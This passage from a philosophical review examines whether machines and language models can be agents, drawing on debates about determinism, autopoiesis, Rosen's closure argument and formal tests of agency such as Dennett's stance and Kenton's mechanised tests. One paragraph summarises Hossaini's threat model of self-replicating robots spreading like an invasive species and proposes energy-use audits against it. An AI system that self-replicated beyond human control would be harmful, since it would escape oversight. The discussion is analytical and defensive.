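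They could answer that in a fully deterministic world the program's control would be only another description of what the electrons do. But an organism's organisation is also part of its complete physical state, and the probabilities quantum theory gives for a brain already depend on how its particles are arranged. If the organisation changed these probabilities further, the theory would be wrong about brains. If it did not, it is hard to see how it could help settle what physics leaves open. This is a form of the problem of downward causation. Mitchell has not entirely made up his mind about it either, and said in a 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired that the question of choice "still niggles at me", because it is hard to escape the thought that the physical machinery is simply working.

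### Steward and Mitchell on machines

Agency incompatibilism implies that a strictly determined machine cannot act, but Steward gives a different reason for excluding computers. In her 2012 article she writes that no clock, computer or mobile phone "has" a body. People think of a cat as owning and directing its paws, but they do not think of a computer and its parts this way. She suggests that the distinction between things that have bodies and things that do not may be the same as that between agents and everything else. In her view, therefore, a source of true randomness would not be enough to make a computer an agent. A walking robot is a harder case, because people may well come to think of it as controlling its legs, and Steward would then have to say whether they were right.

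Mitchell is more open to artificial agents. *Natural and artificial intelligence* (Alfonseca, 2026) quotes the epilogue of *Free Agents*, in which Mitchell argues that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only passively receive data. To tell causes from correlations, a system has to change something and see what happens. It may therefore need a body, though Mitchell allows that this could be a software entity acting in a simulated environment. Alfonseca concludes that current AI programs cannot intervene and observe in this way. But an AI agent that edits a program, runs the tests and reads the error messages is doing so, and the conclusion no longer holds for AI agents, if it ever did.

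Mitchell's other condition is harder to meet. He told Brain Inspired that an artificial agent may need a reason to act one way rather than another, and that in living things this reason ultimately comes from the goal of staying alive. He thought people could probably build a system with a similar architecture, but said it was "very much an open question" whether some other overriding goal would do instead. He did not cite determinism as the obstacle. His 2025 chapter with Potter does mention a relevant difference, which is that someone designed the constraints in a computer to serve a function, whereas organisms evolved theirs.

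### The luck objection

If determinism takes away choice because the past fixes what people do, chance would not obviously restore it. One objection is that an undetermined event is no more the agent's doing than a determined one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart remarked that he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug.

Potter and Mitchell respond that Smart's example assumes a normally deterministic brain with occasional random disturbances. They think indeterminacy is present throughout the brain, so no single random event, such as a quantum trigger, is the source of a choice. But adding randomness does not add control, and they accept that they still have to explain where the control comes from.

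Van Inwagen's version of the objection has no trigger. Jane is deciding whether to spend her holiday in Hawaii or Colorado. She has good reasons for both and chooses Hawaii. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute before the choice and lets it run again, hundreds of times. If the choice is undetermined, she sometimes picks Colorado, and the proportions settle at, say, 57 per cent Hawaii and 43 per cent Colorado. Anyone who had watched 726 replays would think the next one was a matter of chance. A language model with truly random sampling would behave the same way if someone kept giving it the same text.

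McCall and Lowe object that van Inwagen places all the indeterminism in the moment of choice, when it belongs in the deliberation that leads up to it. Potter and Mitchell develop a similar idea with evidence from neuroscience. In many models of decision-making, the brain gradually accumulates noisy evidence for several options, which compete until one reaches a threshold. The brain can raise or lower this threshold depending on how urgent the decision is. Potter and Mitchell argue that a person gives weight to her reasons as she deliberates, so the odds of each choice are not fixed beforehand. They add that evolution could not have stored a set of odds for every situation a person might meet.

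But odds can be fixed without being stored anywhere. A chess program doesn't store a list of its moves for every possible position, yet its state before it calculates determines its move. Similarly, Jane's state before she deliberates could determine how likely she is to choose Hawaii, even if she has to deliberate to find out what she wants. Potter and Mitchell also doubt that objective odds exist for such choices. That may be right, but their evidence for indeterminacy in 2022 was that quantum mechanics gives only probabilities.

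The best and simplest reply, made by several defenders of undetermined free will, is that Jane acts for her own reasons whichever option she takes. If she goes to Hawaii, she goes because she considered the sea and the books she wants to read, not by chance, as a gambler gets a red number. Potter and Mitchell add that control can be imperfect. Someone with a slightly shaky hand pours tea a little differently every time and still gets it into the cup. In their view, an agent needs only enough control to get what it wants at the level of detail it cares about.

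This shows that undetermined creatures can act, but it does not explain why Jane went to Hawaii rather than Colorado, since her reasons and character were the same in every replay. It also makes indeterminacy look unnecessary. If acting for her own reasons is enough to make her an agent, Jane would be just as much an agent if she chose Hawaii in all 726 replays. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a critique of Potter and Mitchell's chapter, similarly objects that, on their account, an organism has control only where it constrains the indeterminacy, so an open future does not make anyone more responsible. Steward can still insist that an agent has to settle something, but her case then rests on that claim alone, because no one has identified any extra control that the openness gives the agent. Van Inwagen believes in free will but regards it as a mystery because, according to *Why Free Will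 Remains a Mystery*, he despairs of solving the problem of luck.

### Sceptics about free will

Others accept that free will is incompatible with determinism, think that chance does not help, and conclude that nobody has free will. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that people have the kind of control that would make them deserve blame or praise simply for what they have done. He imagines neuroscientists manipulating a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. Most people would not hold the man responsible. Pereboom then changes the story so that the scientists program the man at the start of his life, then so that a harsh upbringing replaces the programming, and finally so that there is only ordinary determinism. Pereboom argues that none of these changes affects the man's responsibility, so the man is not responsible in the last case either.

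Pereboom also objects to undetermined choices because nothing about the agent settles which way they go, so the agent seems to disappear at the crucial moment. Hofkirchner's "selection" is puzzling for the same reason. Potter and Mitchell answered this kind of objection in 2022 by saying that beliefs, desires and intentions are not separate from the agent. When all of them work together as an integrated whole, that is the agent causing the action. But if all of them together leave the decision open, the agent in this sense has not settled it.

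Pereboom accepts that people have agency. He thinks that they deliberate, act for reasons and can learn to act better, and that all of this could be true in a deterministic world. But he thinks they lack a basis for deserving punishment.

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion from the biology of behaviour in *Determined* (2023). Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023) summarises his argument that choices reflect neural processes outside a person's control, which genes, upbringing and even hunger have shaped. He accepts that people form intentions and act on them, but asks where the intentions came from. He therefore allows for agency in the sense of acting towards goals but rejects it in Steward's sense, because he thinks a person's history leaves nothing for the person to settle.

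Both sceptics' arguments apply to people as much as to computers. If Sapolsky is right, a chess player has no more options than a chess program, and any difference in agency between them must come from something else.

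## The case that agency needs a self-maintaining system

A chess player, unlike a chess program, has to stay alive. Some biologists and philosophers think this makes the player an agent. In their view, an agent keeps itself in existence, and it has its own goals because it could fail to do so. They argue that machines do not maintain themselves, so they have only the goals people give them. Whether a machine is strictly determined is secondary in this view. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies agency to all algorithms, including those that pick their next operation at random.

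### How a bacterium makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the 1970s. An autopoietic system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. A bacterium does this through three processes that depend on one another. Its metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules. The new protein chains must fold into the right shape to work, which requires the fluid inside the cell to have the right composition. Channels and pumps in the cell's membrane maintain that composition by letting nutrients in and waste out. These channels and pumps are folded proteins, and the membrane consists largely of fats that the metabolism produced.

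Jaeger calls this mutual dependence "organisational closure". A cell contains many constraints, which are structures such as enzymes that channel its chemistry in one direction rather than another. Each constraint helps to produce at least one other and depends on at least one other for its existence. The cell is closed only in this sense, since matter and energy must constantly flow through it. They also flow through a candle flame, but a flame does not make its own wick. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, uses "organisational closure" more broadly, so that even a whirlpool has it, and reserves "autopoietic" for systems that also make their own parts.

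Because a bacterium falls apart if these processes stop, some things are good for it and others bad, regardless of what anyone thinks. Sugar keeps the processes going, while a poison that dissolves the membrane ends them. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, recall the anatomist Xavier Bichat's remark that rocks and planets do not get ill. Nothing is at stake either for a marble resting in equilibrium in a bowl, whereas a cell that is in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

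### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this idea into a test. They compared definitions of agency from several fields, including robotics and psychology, and found that they shared the core idea that an agent does something by itself according to some goal or norm. From this they derived three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros restate these conditions in *Transforming Agency* (2024) and illustrate them with a bacterium.

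To be an individual, a system must produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by building its membrane and everything inside it, whereas a factory makes a thermostat and a technician repairs it. The thermostat also doesn't set its own boundary, since an observer can choose whether to count the boiler and the radiators as part of it.

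Normativity requires that the standard for success or failure come from the system's own activity. A bacterium needs sugar to keep itself going, whereas a thermostat keeps a room at 19 degrees because someone chose that temperature.

Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A person acts when reaching for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes them towards it. Similarly, a bacterium acts when it swims towards sugar, but not when a current carries it there. A patient does not act merely because a nurse does exactly what the patient needs.

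The thermostat comes closest to meeting this last condition, since it changes the room by switching on the heating. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can prompt people to travel to another country, while moving them by force would take vastly more energy. But a tiny change in temperature can likewise make a thermostat release a great deal of heat from a boiler. The thermostat fails a further requirement, that a system regulate its surroundings according to norms it has generated itself. On this account, those norms come from the system's self-production. The three conditions are therefore not independent, and the account relies mostly on individuality.

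### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It does not produce itself, and its activity does not even directly affect it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text, the mathematical operations on it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. It fails the normativity condition because developers choose the measure of error that guides its training, and it does not risk falling apart if it performs badly.

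They judge language models less harshly on interactional asymmetry. A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it retains nothing afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes what it responds to next. Tools and external memory extend this influence. They call the model a "library-that-talks", whose output looks purposeful because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

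One of their arguments about norms is weak. They say that a language model never detects its own mistakes unless somebody prompts it. Yet they report that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. An AI agent that runs tests on its own code can also find and correct errors without further prompting. The better argument is that an uncorrected error does the model no harm, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve.

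Barandiaran and Almendros do not think agency requires metabolism. They think a network of habits can also sustain itself, because people maintain their habits by acting on them. In their view, such a network gives a person an identity with its own norms. A philosopher may work hard to finish a paper because of who she takes herself to be, rather than to avoid starving. This helps account for why people sometimes risk their lives for a cause, which is hard to explain if all goals derive from survival.

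The habit theory also leaves open the possibility that machines could be agents. An AI agent might keep notes on its commitments, act on them, and revise them in light of the results. Unlike habits, these notes would not weaken without use, but a programmer could easily make unused notes fade, and it is hard to believe that this alone would turn a program into an agent. Supporters of the theory still have to explain what else a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour needs to count as agency.

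### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger identifies three differences between organisms and algorithms, the most basic of which is autopoiesis. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody had to give it that goal. An algorithm works towards a target that somebody supplied, even if it is as general as finding patterns in a huge body of text.

Jaeger's second contrast concerns embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because the enzymes that read its genome are made by reading it. The genome also does not encode how these enzymes fold, which depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. A program would be comparable to a genome only if it manufactured the processor it ran on. Jaeger thinks this would take an architecture that nobody yet knows how to design and materials far more adaptable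 than those engineers have now.

The third contrast, between "small" and "large" worlds, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, the possible situations and the aim are well defined. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, so an organism first has to work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because a search needs a defined range of possibilities, and defining that range already requires judging what is relevant. He says that even a bacterium copes with a large world, because it can tell nutrients from toxins.

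The bacterium is a poor example, since it relies on receptors that evolved for particular kinds of chemical. Jaeger also inferred that algorithms cannot use common sense or deal with ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him about agency, report that language models have passed common-sense tests designed to be hard for them. The third contrast is therefore a bad guide to what machines can do. Jaeger could still say that things are relevant only to a program's users, never to the program itself, but that claim depends on the first contrast.

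One of Jaeger's claims resembles Hofkirchner's. He writes that the laws of physics do not fully determine how an organism builds its constraints, and that its behaviour is therefore unforeseeable even in principle. But under strict determinism, the laws and the organism's complete state, including all its existing constraints, together determine its next state. Jaeger does not show that they leave more than one next state open, and his argument from self-production does not need them to.

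### Farnsworth's "Kantian whole"

Farnsworth, a biologist in Belfast, had earlier argued in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017) that the main thing keeping a robot from having free will is that it is not a "Kantian whole", a system in which the existence of each part depends on the whole. The biologist Stuart Kauffman took this idea from Immanuel Kant. Farnsworth's standard example is a bacterial cell, and the simplest chemical model is an "autocatalytic set". This is a network of reactions in which each reaction is sped up by a molecule in the network, and the reactions can build all of the network's molecules from raw materials in the surroundings.

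Farnsworth uses this idea to decide where an agent begins and ends. A Mars rover can drive by itself, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal. The rover seems to form a closed system with its human design team but does not form one alone, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of people, like a very sophisticated hammer.

For free will, he also requires alternative options, an internal model to predict the results of each, and an internal goal to choose between them. He accepts List's argument that a system can have several options even if its parts are determined, and he thinks an ordinary computer could in principle do the necessary calculations. So in his view, neither determinism nor a lack of computing power prevents a robot from having free will.

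Parents produce a baby and keep it alive, yet it is not their tool, so dependence on others cannot be the whole problem. The relevant difference must be that a baby's body builds and repairs itself from the food its parents provide, whereas the rover only uses up its parts.

### Rosen's argument that life is not computable

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen offered a mathematical reason to think that no computer could have the organisation of a living thing. His model has three components, each of which is a mapping that turns one thing into another:

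f: A → B

Φ: B → H(A, B)

β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

Here f is metabolism, which turns raw materials A into products B. H(A, B) is the set of possible mappings from A to B, including f. Φ is repair, which uses the products of metabolism to make f again. The third mapping, β, makes Φ and is itself a product of f. Rosen used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings about a change, such as an enzyme in a reaction. The system makes all three mappings itself and takes only raw materials from outside, so he described it as closed to efficient causation.

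Korbak, in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, reconstructs the argument that Rosen built on this model. In outline, it runs:

1. All organisms are closed to efficient causation.
2. Any system closed to efficient causation has some models that no computer can run.
3. If organisms were mechanisms, a computer could run every model of them.
4. So organisms are not mechanisms.

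Step 2 relies on the circular dependency. Specifying f requires Φ, which requires β, which requires f, so a step-by-step procedure seems to have no starting point.

Korbak replies that the circle appears only because Rosen left out time. A cell's present enzymes help to make its later ones, not themselves. If each component carries a time index, f at one step can depend on Φ at the step before, Φ on an earlier β, and β on an earlier f. The circle becomes a chain of steps that a computer can calculate from any starting state. Machine-learning programs often handle mutually dependent quantities similarly, improving one while holding the other fixed, then swapping. Korbak also cites researchers who have expressed Rosen's systems in several standard models of computation. In *Closing the Loop*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) likewise add time to a successor of Rosen's model, as part of a computational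 theory of living systems.

Rosen still has defenders. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper mainly about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) cite proofs by Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie that closure is all or nothing. They conclude that adding more mechanical parts can never produce it. Korbak answers Louie that a proof about mathematical objects applies to cells only if cells match those objects, which is partly an empirical question. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) also finds a gap in the mathematics, because the existence of β does not follow from the rest of the model. Closure therefore has to be a postulate about living things.

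Korbak has the stronger argument. Every living cell came from an earlier state of itself or its parent, so a model without time omits what breaks the circle. Rosen's argument fails, but that does not make a cell a computer. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, discuss the governor of a steam engine, which regulates the engine through its physical design. An algorithm can model the governor even though the governor does not run one. The claim that machines lack agency because they do not maintain themselves can therefore be defended without Rosen's argument.

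### Simulated cells

If a computer can simulate a self-producing system such as a cell, is the simulated cell an agent? Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, as artificial-life researchers have shown, but doubts that the result would have all the essential features of life. Bishop and Nasuto appeal to John Searle's point that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The simulation is a different physical process from the storm, and they think adding detail would not change that.

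A simulated pocket calculator really does add, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. Simulated self-maintenance would be real if self-maintenance consists in a pattern of organisation, but not if it consists in the actual production of matter. Supporters of the position disagree about which it is. Farnsworth argued in 2018 that an organism's identity lies in the information that its structure embodies. If so, transistors could embody the same information as the molecules that control *Stentor*, a single-celled organism. Soto and Sonnenschein maintain that an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular materials that perform them.

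Jaeger points out that a program uses no energy to persist, and that people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. But laboratories also keep bacteria in freezers for years and then revive them, so the difference appears only when both are active. A thawed bacterium has to work to stay intact, while a running program usually stays intact whatever it does, because the hardware and the people who maintain it preserve the program. A simulated cell falls in between. Its pattern would break up if its simulated metabolism failed, but that metabolism protects it only from dangers within the program and does nothing to maintain the computer, which would keep running without it.

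### Goals that come from evolution

Jaeger and Ball both object that a machine's goals come from its designers. But bacteria did not choose their goals either. Farnsworth concedes that natural selection created an organism's overall goal and that the organism inherited it from its parents. If a system's own goals must originate within it, then bacteria have no goals of their own.

One could point out that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purposes to impose on anything, but it is unclear why this should matter. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium identical to a natural one, molecule for molecule. It would need sugar just as much as the natural one, even if they had made it to clean up oil.

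Soto and Sonnenschein would instead distinguish organisms from flames by their history. Each organism comes from an earlier organism, while a flame can arise spontaneously. But if agency required such a history, the first living cells could not have been agents, however closely they resembled their descendants.

A better reply is that a bacterium's goal is its own because the cell, as it is now, will die without sugar, wherever that need came from. This supports the claim that organisms have their own goals, but it also removes one of the main arguments against machine agency. If origins do not matter, the fact that people designed a robot does not show that its goals are not its own. The test is whether the robot's continued existence depends on what it does.

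### Machines that maintain themselves

Some machines already maintain themselves to a small degree. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but it cannot replace a worn brush or make a new one. In a 2025 issue of the journal *Organisms*, biologists and engineers discussed how much more of their own maintenance machines might do.

Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency. They argue that an AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself, or generate its own hardware, and that any agency it seemed to have would really be that of its makers. They also ask whether the system or its creator would judge if its actions had succeeded. These points describe existing machines reasonably well, but they don't prove that future machines will have the same limits. If a machine would break down unless it found energy and spare parts,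 its success would not depend only on its creator's opinion.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from a similar idea of agency and suggests that machines might acquire it before intelligence, since bacteria had agency long before anything was intelligent. He describes a 1998 experiment in which a crude robot with a small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a robot could also produce its own replacements, he argues, it could spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. He proposes engineering standards to stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use to detect any that do.

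Learning to avoid obstacles falls far short of manufacturing motors and chips, and Hossaini gives no example of a machine that makes its own parts. His article therefore shows that biological-style agency in machines is conceivable, but it doesn't show that it is close. Hossaini and the two biologists all tie agency to self-maintenance, so his disagreement with them is mainly about what engineers could build.

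Suppose engineers built a robot that found its own power, then one that replaced its worn parts from a store, and finally a colony of robots that mined metal and made everything it needed. If closure is all or nothing, as Bishop and Nasuto hold, only the colony could be an agent. But a person with a pacemaker is still an agent, even though she depends on a part her body did not make and cannot repair, so agency cannot require complete closure. If partial closure is enough, agency may well come in degrees, as Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria do, and even the simpler robots could have some goals of their own. This reasoning applies even if the robots' programs are deterministic.

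## The case that agency is whatever the best description attributes

Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent, whatever it is made of, if treating it as having beliefs and goals is a good way to predict it. He would therefore have set aside how these robots are built and repaired. Computer scientists have since turned versions of his idea into mathematical tests, which do not always give the same result.

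### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. For a chess program, this means tracking the voltages in billions of transistors. The design stance assumes that the system works as its makers intended. Someone who has read the program's code can work out how it will score each move without knowing about its transistors. The intentional stance treats the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. An opponent who has never seen the code can then predict that the program will take her queen if she leaves it undefended.

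The intentional stance gives quick but imprecise predictions. Dennett (1991) remarked in *Real Patterns* that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty. The physical stance could in principle leave just one, but nobody could finish the calculation during the game.

On this view, determinism cannot count against agency, because taking the intentional stance requires no assumptions about how a system's parts work. If the opponent learned that the chess program was strictly determined, she would still expect it to take her queen. Dennett's followers can therefore reject the claim that an agent must have more than one possible action. A program that picked its moves at random would be harder to predict from the intentional stance, so randomness would not make it more of an agent.

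### Real patterns

This may seem to make beliefs and goals merely convenient fictions. Dennett compared them to centres of gravity, which are not parts of objects but still help engineers work out whether something will topple. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied that some abstract objects deserve to be taken more seriously than others. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it.

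To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett used six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make a row of black squares, but added a different amount of random noise to each. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. For a frame with little noise, stating the rule and listing the few exceptions takes far fewer. The list of exceptions grows as the noise increases, and for the noisiest frame this method saves nothing. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

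Gliders in the Game of Life pass this test, since "a glider is moving down and to the right" replaces a long list of live and dead cells. Beliefs and goals pass it too if they summarise what people do more briefly than a record of every movement. Under Dennett's "mild realism", the patterns exist whether or not people notice them, though which ones people notice depends on their senses, knowledge and interests. The output of a pseudorandom number generator, for example, looks patternless, but a short rule and a seed reproduce all of it.

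To decide whether something is an agent, one has to compare the best description in terms of goals with the best one that leaves them out. A description can be short without describing an agent. Newton's laws, for example, summarise the orbits of the planets very briefly without reference to goals.

### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis is a direct description of how a system responds to what it observes. An "agent" hypothesis is a goal, together with the prediction that the system will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally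 simple. At the other extreme, a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is better described as an agent even when it picks moves without searching ahead, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is simply to win.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's response depends on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. This gives 24 situations and, with four possible moves in each, more than 10^14 deterministic devices. An agent has one of four goals, to reach a particular balloon, and may make mistakes. Each group of hypotheses gives the observed path an average probability. If both groups are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

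P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 11.31 under the agent hypotheses and 18.16 under the device hypotheses, where a lower number means a better prediction. The path was therefore e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940, times more likely if the triangle was an agent. The probability that it was an agent was 940/941, or about 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the scores were 37.48 for agents and 18.01 for devices, so the device hypotheses predicted the path much better.

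The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The devices scored 64.49. The agents scored 30.30 if they could change goals along the way, but 92.14 if they could not. The observer would therefore attribute the same path to an agent if the hypotheses allowed goals to change, and to a device if they did not. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

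The devices raise a similar difficulty. If they included every possible program, some would plan routes to balloons. Describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a general planning program, so the agent hypotheses could never gain more than a limited advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run. Dennett could also reply that a device containing a planner and a goal is an agent.

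### What a system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that a test based only on actual behaviour might mistake the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water.

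Their main example is a mouse that stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips into the other one with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, it has only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should start choosing left. If it does, it counts as an agent. Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

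The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room falls below 19 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets even colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the process that trains a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

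A bacterium may do no better than the thermostat. If a sugar became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards it, and only natural selection would change how its descendants behaved. This criterion therefore separates systems that respond to the consequences of their actions from those that do not, rather than organisms from machines. It also does not depend on determinism, because it can distinguish between two strictly determined chess programs. A program that works out its moves from the rules would play differently if someone entered a new rule, but one that looks up its moves in a fixed table would not.

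### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems one can consistently treat as pursuing a goal. They describe a system only by how likely it is to produce each output, given its earlier inputs and outputs. They then pair it with an imagined environment, which represents its supposed beliefs, and a success signal, which represents its goal. The interpretation is consistent if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of success in that environment.

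Every system has at least one such interpretation. In an imagined environment where success is guaranteed, for example, all behaviours are equally good. McGregor and colleagues also ask when a behaviour can be the only optimal one for some goal, and they prove that this is possible exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. Suppose a system tosses a coin to choose between two actions. If tossing the coin is optimal, always taking one of the actions must be just as good, so the coin toss is not the only optimal behaviour. But for a deterministic system, one can always imagine an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible.

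This result is awkward for Hofkirchner because strictly determined systems are the only ones whose behaviour a goal can completely specify. But it is not evidence that they are agents, since it applies to rocks as well. McGregor and colleagues call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". There is always a goal that fits a system's behaviour, so finding one is not enough to show that the system is an agent. They doubt that such contrived goals would be useful explanations, and concede that their framework cannot yet determine which attributions are better, a judgement on which Dennett's view depends.

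The result about determinism also has an exception for systems with limited abilities. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) bases it on a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, his chance of taking the second is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the single best strategy that uses no memory, although chance helps here only because the driver cannot remember.

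### Whether agency depends on the describer

The main objection to Dennett's view is that it seems to put agency in the describer rather than the system. Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which could calculate the future from the position of every particle, would not need the intentional stance. It would be strange if people stopped being agents whenever such an observer looked at them. Dennett's account of patterns offers a reply, since a description of a person in terms of goals would still be shorter than a list of particles, even if the observer never used it.

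Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), arguing that agency is always relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices about how to look at a system. They start from the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, but count having a goal and adapting to pursue it as separate conditions. They argue that each of the four depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine.

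The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Abel and colleagues make the same point about a learning program, whose boundary may or may not include its random number generator. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the analysis includes. They also note that one could say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the "goal" of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

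Kenton and colleagues had already found that their own test depends on such choices. When they analyse the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint comes out as the decision and correct readings as the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is more permissive still. It interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs about a situation the machine can only partly observe, and even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts.

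The choice of boundary also matters for the debate about determinism. Suppose a language model picks its words using random numbers from physical noise. If the system includes the source of the noise, the same complete state can lead to different words, but if the noise is an input, the system is strictly determined. Anyone who thinks agency requires an open future therefore has to explain why one boundary is the right one.

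However, Abel and colleagues do not establish their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but a passenger still has a definite speed relative to the ground or the train. Some frames may also be better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a way to choose. Supporters of the self-maintenance view could add that a bacterium's boundary is not up to an observer, since the cell makes its own membrane. Abel and colleagues also argue informally, leaving an exact definition of a reference frame and a proof of their claim to future work.

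### Looking inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective, not of the system. They also think behaviour alone is a poor guide, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. Results can also hide what a system is capable of, as when an excellent poker player loses because of bad cards. This is less of a problem for Kenton's test, which considers what a system would do in other circumstances.

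They propose looking at how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

| Class | How the response R depends on the input I | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system only scales its input, and the scaling does not depend on that input | A simple thermostat |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed rule T transforms the input, and the result can depend on past inputs | A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it received earlier |
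| III | R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)). The system's own responses change the rule | A memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity |

Here ε is random error, and G is the rule for updating T. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III is not enough. In simulations, the simple thermostat responded at once and kept no trace of earlier inputs. The ordinary memristor's response depended on its past in a fixed way, while the adaptive memristor's response gradually changed.

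The thermostat is a poor illustration. In the simulation, it switches on and off according to a clock, regardless of its input. The thermostat that acts only below 19 and above 21 degrees has a memory, so it belongs in Class II by the paper's definitions. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, under Class II.

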